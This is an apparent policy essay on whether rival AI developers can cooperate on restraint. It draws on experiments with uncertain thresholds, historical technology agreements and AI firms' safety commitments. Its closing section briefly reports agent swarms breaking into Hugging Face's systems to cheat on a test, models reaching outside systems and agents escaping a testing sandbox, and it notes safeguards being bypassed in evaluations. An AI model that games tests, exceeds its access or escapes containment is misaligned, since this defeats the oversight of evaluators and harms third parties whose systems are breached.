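Uncertainty about the target, by contrast, turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the loss is 30 again, but the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Once total giving is within this range, each further unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This reduces the giver's expected loss by 0.3 and the whole group's by 3, but the giver gives up 1. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing, and all end up with 10. If everyone gave 15, they would certainly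 avoid the disaster and keep 25 each.

In the laboratory games reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), players almost always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold that would trigger it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold.

Knowing the threshold more precisely can restore cooperation. In the example above, once the players know the target to within 15 either way, each unit given lowers the chance of disaster by a thirtieth, which makes it worth its cost to the giver. Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a second experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), and found a similar dividing line. Groups facing more uncertainty than this nearly always crossed the threshold, while groups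 facing less uncertainty often avoided crossing it. Small improvements in knowledge may therefore not help until they bring the range below the dividing line.

The players in these experiments knew how likely each possible threshold was, but Dannenberg and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, withheld the odds from some groups. Groups that knew the threshold always reached it. Uncertainty made contributions more erratic, and unknown odds did the most harm. Early, credible commitments by some players helped groups cope with the uncertainty.

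AI rivals are in the worst of these positions, since there are no agreed odds for the level of capability at which developers would lose control. On this evidence, research into where that level lies would help cooperation more than another estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. Rivals could also agree on a limit and penalise anyone who crossed it. In the example, a penalty of more than 15 for giving less than 15 would make every player give 15, wherever the true threshold was. This works only if the rivals can detect violations and are willing to impose the penalty.

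### An unknown deadline

A group may also not know how long it has to act. Domingos and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*. Their players, too, had to reach a target or risk losing their money, but some groups did not know which round would be the last.

Players who did not know the deadline gave more in the early rounds, and more of them based their contributions on what the others had just given. Contributions also became more unequal. When the uncertainty was large, groups seemed to succeed less often, though the successful ones showed strong reciprocity.

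Forecasts that AGI might arrive anywhere between 2028 and 2050 could therefore encourage some rivals to show restraint early, but that restraint would be fragile. A player who contributes early and sees no response may stop contributing. Early contributions in the climate game bring the whole group closer to safety, whereas an AI lab that pauses early may only let its rivals catch up.

### Talk, pledges and votes

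In one experiment, 240 students played a version of Milinski and colleagues' game in groups of six. Some groups began with inherited differences in wealth, and some could announce what they intended to give. Announcements raised the success rate from 50 to 70 percent among equal groups and from 20 to 60 percent among unequal groups. Rich players in successful groups tended to show early that they would make up for the inequality.

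Communication helps here because the players want to coordinate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that messages about how players felt and what they expected improved results, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages made cooperative players more willing to keep contributing when the group had fallen behind, but free riders ignored them. A hotline or regular talks between AI rivals might therefore keep worried governments from giving up on cooperation too soon, but would do little to stop a government that had decided to race.

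In *An experimental investigation into ‘pledge and review’ in climate negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the approach of the Paris climate agreement, under which countries choose their own pledges and others then review them. In the laboratory, a review stage led players to propose higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they gave. Higher pledges from AI companies would likewise be weak evidence of restraint if companies faced no consequences for falling short.

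Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Schneider and Weber in which players chose how long to stay with the same partner. Cooperative players were more likely to commit to long relationships, and cooperation was higher in long relationships that players had chosen than in equally long ones that the experimenters had imposed. A rival's willingness to sign a long agreement may therefore reveal something about its intentions. They also describe an experiment by Cox and colleagues in which cooperation rose when players could see how a partner had behaved in earlier games. This result supports keeping open records of conduct, although it fits poorly with the theory that cooperation in a finite game depends on doubt about a partner's type.

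Binding rules had the clearest effect. In *Cooperating with the Future*, Hauser and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than half in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, later groups got nothing. A greedy minority almost always destroyed the pool when players decided individually, but groups consistently preserved it when they voted and everyone had to take the median of the votes.

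A vote restrains greedy players and assures cautious ones that their sacrifice won't be wasted. But it worked only when it bound everyone. If two players ignore the vote and take 20 each, the other three can take barely 3 each without destroying the pool. An AI agreement that leaves out one leading developer would have the same problem. The experimenters also enforced the vote at no cost to the players, and no one can do that for two great powers.

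### Role-playing an AI crisis

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes the laboratory game closest to the subject of AI, a race in which players who fell behind were more inclined to develop unsafely. Even in this game, players choose between two buttons, while real officials can also negotiate, spy, seize a company or misread a warning.

Role-playing exercises allow such choices. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and leading AI companies over several simulated years. They invest in research and set policies, partly in secret, while facilitators decide how the technology develops and what each action achieves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. The players included students and people who work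 in policy or technology.

Across the games, races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Teams reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. A team with poor cybersecurity could lose its lead, because rivals could steal what they had failed to develop. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game completely. The interests of companies and their governments often diverged.

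These patterns agree with much of the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because the games are not independent of it. Facilitators who believe that racing is dangerous may decide that a team that neglects safety has caused a disaster, and players then learn what the facilitators already believed. The conclusions also rest largely on what facilitators remembered and thought important, and people who sign up for a game about AI catastrophe may already worry about it more than most officials do.

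The games also did not isolate causes. If agreements lasted longer in games with inspections, that might be because the players who set up inspections were already more cooperative. Facilitators could test this by randomly choosing which games allow inspections. Twenty games of each kind would probably be enough to detect an increase from 30 to 70 percent in the share of agreements that survived, but not an increase from 50 to 60 percent.

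Role-play is better at finding problems than at estimating probabilities. If a treaty collapses in even one game because nobody knows who may authorise an inspection, that is enough to show that negotiators should settle the point. But the game doesn't show how often real treaties would collapse for that reason.

### Students, small stakes and known rules

The stakes in these experiments were small. In one of Dal Bó's games, a player whose partner defected gained 12.5 cents by defecting too, and no player in the climate games lost their own money. Much larger stakes could make governments more careful than students if they fear extinction, or less careful if they hope for permanent dominance. The share of students who cooperated is therefore a poor guide to the share of states that would. Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, especially where theory explains the difference,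 as it does for uncertain thresholds.

The repeated games also favour retaliation, because a betrayal never weakens the victim. An experiment in which each betrayal reduced the victim's power to retaliate would better test whether cooperation can survive a race for dominance.

Students also play for themselves, while negotiators represent other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which groups elected representatives to play the climate game for them and could vote them out afterwards. Voters favoured selfish players, who gave too little and relied on fairer ones to make up the difference. The fairer players mostly did, so groups still avoided disaster, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained most. In a contest between two nuclear powers, the other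 side might refuse to make up the difference.

Finally, the experimenters wrote the rules and explained them to everyone. Players might not know the threshold or which round was the last, but they had the same information about the danger, and they knew what counted as cooperation and what they would earn from it. A government that thinks AI is about to escape human control and one that thinks it is an ordinary industrial technology would first have to agree on what the danger is, what counts as cooperation, and what each would gain from it.

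## Historical agreements made before a technology's effects were known

Unlike players in an experiment, who can be told the rules, the scientists and governments who tried to restrain new technologies in the past had to negotiate without knowing what a technology could do, who would gain most from it or, in some cases, how to detect cheating.

| Case | What nobody knew | Main mechanism | What happened |
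|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Whether a chain reaction was possible | A norm among physicists | Failed in 1939, held within the United States in 1940 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | How long the American monopoly would last | An international authority | Never agreed |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | What the continent was worth | A commitment to set claims aside, with inspection | Still in force |
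| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | What new biology would make possible | A commitment without inspection | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Asilomar, 1974–75 | Whether altered microbes were dangerous | A norm among biologists, then official rules | The pause held, and research resumed under safeguards |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | How fast the ozone layer would thin, and when substitutes would be ready | An institution with adjustable limits | Parties moved from a 50 percent cut to a full phase-out |

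### Physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi of Columbia University thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by preparing for the worst.

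On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. Szilard later recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had asked Joliot not to publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, the letter only raised the possibility of withholding publication and promised a cable if the Americans decided anything. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published their discovery that fission does release neutrons.

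While the number of neutrons was still unpublished, Szilard's friends proposed a formal plan. Journals would receive papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The Columbia group held back its papers, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and leading British physicists offered their support.

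Joliot refused. His group found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, especially as the proposal seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. A news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so the Americans seemed to be publishing while asking others to wait. Joliot's group feared that others would not cooperate, as players in a stag hunt do, and a letter from Fermi might have reassured them. But Joliot also wanted to publish because he believed in open science, expected the manuscripts to leak, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power.

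In April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed.

The norm of secrecy returned a year later. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the result secret. German physicists mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without government involvement. Authors were promised credit from the original submission date.

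The physics had become more worrying by then, but the war mattered at least as much. As German troops were defeating France, the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. The norm held among scientists who competed for credit but feared the same enemy. It did nothing to restrain that enemy, so it is better evidence about cooperation between laboratories within one country or alliance than between hostile states. The norm also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals and guessed why.

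### The Baruch Plan and the question of who goes first

During World War II, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of American military science, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last no more than three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they saw international agreement as the only protection against secret research and surprise attack. A group of government consultants then considered how to control the technology. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons* quotes their view that there was "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection. They wanted an international authority to run the dangerous activities itself.

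Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that fear of a weapon had never stopped people from using it. He therefore wanted violations to be punished, and he wanted no great power to be able to veto the punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this veto provision "unrealistic". The provision could remove a great power's legal protection, but punishing that power would still risk war.

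Under the American proposal, the United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working. Days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. The American proposal would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own project while its rival was still armed. The Soviet proposal would have disarmed the United States before inspectors could be sure that nobody else was building a bomb.

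Smaller steps could have reduced these risks. For example, the United States might have destroyed a few bombs each time inspectors gained access to another set of sites. But no sequence of steps could have removed the advantage American scientists had in knowing how to make a bomb.

Stalin might have rejected any terms, though historians have blamed the American ones for the failure. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. They could also wait for a bomb of their own, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and much as Bush and Conant had expected.

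The two powers accepted intrusive inspection only much later. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes the START I treaty, which entered into force in 1994 and let each side inspect suspect sites at short notice and keep inspectors permanently at certain facilities. By then both sides had large arsenals and understood the technology well, so neither had to accept permanent inferiority to sign.

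### Antarctica before anyone knew its value

Seven governments claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. Dodds notes that military and civilian commentators talked of coal, oil, gas and uranium. American newspapers imagined Soviet missile bases there, although Beck, in *Fifty years on*, points out that the weapons of the time had too short a range for such bases to make much sense. Beck thinks governments had little wish to arm the continent and mainly wanted to keep rivals from gaining an advantage there.

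Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, nothing a state did in Antarctica while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken a territorial claim. This removed one reason to race, since building more bases could no longer improve a government's legal position. Article VII opened every station to inspection, and Article IX provided for regular meetings to adapt the rules. To get the treaty, the United States gave up the right to use nuclear explosions in Antarctica for peaceful purposes, according to *Cold Calculations*.

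Accounts of the Antarctic Treaty's success emphasize different causes. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought that the negotiators were driven by fear of chaos over territorial claims, since they had little to gain from the treaty but much to lose without it. The Soviet delegate credited the scientific cooperation of the International Geophysical Year and better relations between the superpowers. Timing also helped, as the twelve governments signed about five months before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed. The agreement followed sixty secret meetings, and President Eisenhower had overruled his military chiefs to include the Soviet Union.

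The Antarctic Treaty looks like a good example of an agreement made before the parties knew who would benefit, but that uncertainty has never been fully resolved. Nobody has found a mineral deposit there that would be profitable to mine. The parties negotiated rules for mining in the 1980s, but Australia decided in 1989 not to ratify them and sought full environmental protection instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists and politicians fall into step*. The Madrid Protocol of 1991 then prohibited mining. States can more easily give up a benefit that might not exist than one that a rival is about to gain, so the treaty's durability is weak evidence of how they would behave if one of them were close to a decisive AI system.

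### A biological weapons ban that nobody could check

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the British draft prohibited research and provided for on-site verification, but the final American and Soviet text did neither. States signed the treaty in April 1972.

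A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Its scientists set out to use molecular genetics to make germs more harmful, harder to treat and harder to detect. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them in civilian ministries and in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely.

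The Soviet leaders had decided to cheat before they signed the convention, so their cheating was not a change of mind prompted by later improvements in the technology. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, a former insider, likewise dates the start of the programme's great expansion to Moscow's endorsement of the convention.

Western governments suspected Soviet violations long before they had proof. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that American officials made accusations over an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, and that Soviet officials angrily denied them. Firm evidence came in October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Under Fearon's formula for detection lags, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, ordinary retaliation after a lag of 17 and a half years deters only the few parties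 with a discount rate below about 4 percent a year.

Discovery did not end the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to close it, but left the officials who had run it in their posts. Talks on access to the military laboratories broke down in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

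American deception may have made matters worse. After the United States renounced biological weapons, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret American programme was continuing. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas thought the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The deception does not appear in the available Soviet leadership documents, but these date only from 1986 onwards.

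Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's reliance on self-reporting and conclude that an AI agreement would need effective verification. That seems right, but negotiators might not have been able to get the same treaty with inspectors added. The Soviet Union might have refused to sign, and the United States later rejected one proposed verification method because it could have exposed companies' secrets. Inspectors can also miss violations. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

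### Biologists pause their own research

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into living cells. Nobody knew whether a microbe altered this way might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to postpone the riskiest experiments until a conference could discuss them. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

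About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to let most of the work resume under safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) gave ignorance of the risks as the reason for caution. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. The precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. They said some experiments should wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and those that used more than ten litres of culture to make potentially harmful products.

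The rules were strict at first, and the scientists expected to revise them as they learned more. They also planned to breed bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, which they thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore gave up much less by accepting limits, because they could continue most of their work instead of choosing between a ban and no rules. The US National Institutes of Health soon turned the recommendations into official guidelines, then relaxed them in later years as the feared accidents did not occur.

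According to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), Luis Campos, a historian of the Asilomar conference, distinguishes three views of it: some people admire it as responsible self-government, some think it disrupted useful research for no good reason, and others think an elite used it to avoid outside regulation. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) draws on the history of the first official guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. A critique republished by the Center for Genetics and Society accepts that Asilomar protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but blames this model of self-regulation for later public distrust.

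The scientists at Asilomar felt outside pressure. One of the few non-scientists present recalled, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that his task was to warn them how severely society would react if a dangerous organism escaped. Their restraint may have come partly from the threat of law as well as from conscience.

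It also helped that only a handful of laboratories could do this work and that the full pause lasted only about seven months. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) casts doubt on whether such a meeting could succeed today. The Bayh-Dole Act later brought heavy investment into biotechnology, and researchers became reluctant to discuss unpublished work in case a competitor got there first. There was already some commercial interest in 1974, however, when two of the inventors applied for a patent.

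The organisers ruled out discussion of biological warfare, partly because the 1972 convention already covered it. The Soviet Union was then secretly applying molecular genetics to weapons. A norm about laboratory accidents could hold among scientists who all wanted to avoid them, but it had no effect on a government that wanted dangerous microbes.

### Ozone limits that could change with the evidence

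By 1987 scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and suspected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and electronics. They did not yet have firm proof, and the chemical industry still lacked substitutes for some uses. Governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut production and consumption of the main CFCs to half their 1986 levels. The *Montreal Protocol* (EUR-Lex) lets a two-thirds majority of the parties decide otherwise before that limit takes effect.

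Much of the negotiation concerned trade, as Robert Reinstein, an American negotiator, describes in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. The European Community, which exported about 40 percent of what it made, wanted to limit only production, while the United States wanted to limit consumption. If the Community made 100 units and used 60 at home, it could halve production, stop exporting and still have 50 units for its own users. Countries that relied on European exports would have lost their whole supply.

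Reinstein and a European colleague worked out over dinner that the only solution was to limit both. Neither could propose this because each had orders to hold to his side's position, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it and then pretended to find it interesting. Even the American government nearly failed to agree, because its environmental agency wanted a harder line.

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced a ban on trade in the chemicals it controlled and possible restrictions on products that contained them. Reinstein recalls that the purpose was to show countries like South Korea that they could not gain by selling cheap refrigerators made with CFCs. Members never had to impose the restrictions, because everyone eventually joined. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, unless their consumption per person passed an agreed limit earlier. Richer countries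 later paid into a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and by 2010 all 142 developing countries had stopped using CFCs, according to the International Science Council.

The evidence soon became more alarming and the substitutes more promising. In June 1990, less than three years after the first agreement, the parties used scientific and technical assessments to tighten the limits, as recorded in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. A panel of government and industry experts advised on what was feasible, so the companies that had to comply helped decide how quickly the limits would tighten.

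Participants and researchers explain the Montreal Protocol's success differently. Reinstein stresses industry's presence at the negotiations. *The Battle of Montreal* (2019) emphasises leadership by the United States and the UN Environment Programme. Commercial interest also helped, since the American company DuPont was working on substitutes while its British competitor ICI had none ready. An American negotiator suspected the Europeans of protecting ICI. Several of these factors favoured agreement at once, which helped the protocol's designers but makes it difficult to say how much the adjustable terms achieved by themselves.

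AI developers would have a stronger reason to break an agreement than the countries that signed the Montreal Protocol. A country that secretly made CFCs could sell cheap refrigerators, but it could not use the profits to dominate everyone else. Even so, researchers have found signs in recent years that some countries may have increased production in violation of the protocol.

### Whether the American nuclear monopoly is an exception

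Nobody in the other five cases expected to gain permanent dominance within a few years. The Baruch Plan may be an exception, because only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it might have tried to use them to impose lasting terms.

Bush and Conant had expected the American nuclear monopoly to be short, and less secrecy protected it than many people assumed. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how physicists in Pennsylvania used the official report on the bomb to work out further sensitive details on their own. The United States also had only a few bombs at first, and owning them did not help it invent the next weapon. A rival that survived four years and then built its own bomb would remove much of the American advantage.

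With AI, a four-year lead might be enough to make the leader's advantage permanent. Suppose the leader's systems let it do two years' worth of research every year, while its rival still does one. After four years, the lead would have grown to eight years. The rival could reach the leader's original position in that time and still be unable to resist.

The American nuclear monopoly is only a partial precedent. It does show that a laggard may continue its own weapons project when the leader offers international control but keeps its weapons in the meantime, as the Soviet Union did. The earlier fear of a German bomb, which resembled the fear of a rival's decisive AI system, led American physicists to keep secrets from Germany and their government to build a bomb as fast as possible. In both cases a government that feared a rival's lead chose to race, but two cases from the same decade are weak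 evidence for a general rule.

### How far the analogies go

With only six cases, a feature shared by all the successes may have nothing to do with why they succeeded. People usually count Antarctica, Asilomar and Montreal as successes, and all three had rules that the parties could revise. But if a feature occurs in three of the six cases at random, it has a one-in-twenty chance of matching exactly those three. A historian who considered ten such unrelated features would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The three successes also had lower stakes than the failures, which may explain their success instead.

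The sample is also biased toward famous cases. In *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (Central Florida Public Media, 2025), Campos said that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many ways. Few people remember meetings where scientists failed to agree on a pause, or treaties that no government thought worth proposing. Wasil and colleagues likewise studied only agreements that governments had made.

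The older technologies also gave people time to correct their mistakes. The physicists failed to keep fission secret in 1939 but could try again in 1940, when important discoveries were still unpublished. Ozone negotiators could start with a 50 percent cut and strengthen it three years later. Just drafting the Antarctic Treaty took about 18 months, and a government that expects AGI in 2028 might see that as most of the time it has left.

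## What AI developers have promised and done

AI developers have been promising restraint since at least 2018, when OpenAI published its charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter left the details for later but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

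OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to trigger its charter's promise to stop competing, and the promise would apply just when OpenAI had the most to lose by stopping. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts AGI in 2028 or 2029, which is close to the charter's threshold, yet OpenAI has kept competing with his company. This doesn't violate the charter, because OpenAI may consider Google DeepMind less likely to succeed than Hassabis does, or less careful than the charter requires. But rivals can't rely on the promise in their planning when OpenAI has so many grounds for deciding that it doesn't apply.

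State officials later got firmer terms when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit corporation with a public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group thinks the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This at least gives outside officials a rule to enforce.

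### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They agreed, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, to share information about risks, and to protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a model. The commitments did not limit how fast the companies developed AI.

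Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. These commitments did not depend on what rivals did. But each company set its own thresholds, so a company that wanted to keep going could set them high. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline for publishing them.

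In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score all sixteen companies that had made the commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54 percent. A company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it would score as badly as one that neglects them. Rivals also have difficulty telling the two apart, because they too see mostly what a company chooses to publish.

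Outside testers can find flaws that developers have missed. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and three private evaluators among its testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the American institute, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack on it that worked about half the time.

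But testers depend on the developer for time and access. The British institute needed six hours of expert work to find a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final version.

Promises about resources are no easier to check. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, claimed that the company had not kept its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety. Altman later reaffirmed the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, but outsiders had no records to check whether the company had kept it.

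Four rival developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the same outside evaluator, METR, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a separate review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report on the risk from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR could publish this criticism but had no power to delay a model over it.

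### Clauses that loosen a promise

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The case for such a clause is that one company's precautions protect the public less once the same dangerous capability is available elsewhere.

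Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was stricter. It sorted models into safety levels, and in it Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also promised to define the fourth level, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a third-level model without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

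In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise too. It would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this argument at intermediate levels of danger, where slowing down alone achieves little. But if several companies adopt such clauses, one reckless release lets OpenAI relax its requirements, and a rival can then cite OpenAI's change to justify relaxing its own. Having to announce any change slows this process and gives others a chance to object, but the developer with the weakest standards still has too much influence over everyone else's.

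Then, in June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismissed this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The objection is fair, but a pledge that depended only on the few companies able to overtake Anthropic would be harder to dismiss.

### July to November 2026

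In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter. The same month, a swarm of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to cheat on a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement-learning training, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests, and in August the company said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies had good reason to stop regardless of what their rivals did, because their own safeguards had just failed. The pauses show that developers will interrupt training after an accident, but they are weak evidence of cooperation.

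Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first of these steps.

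Musk replied "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed early that afternoon that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also promised to match the pledge on evaluators. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

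Amodei also limited the restraint he offered to the size of American companies' lead over China, which nobody can measure exactly. If they slowed down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google for agreeing to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes them as subscribers who believe a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. A week later OpenAI announced a second training pause, after its agents again escaped a secure testing environment.

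On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to independent outside auditors. Its main value may be that each company saw the others sign, so any company without an auditor will now be expected to explain why.

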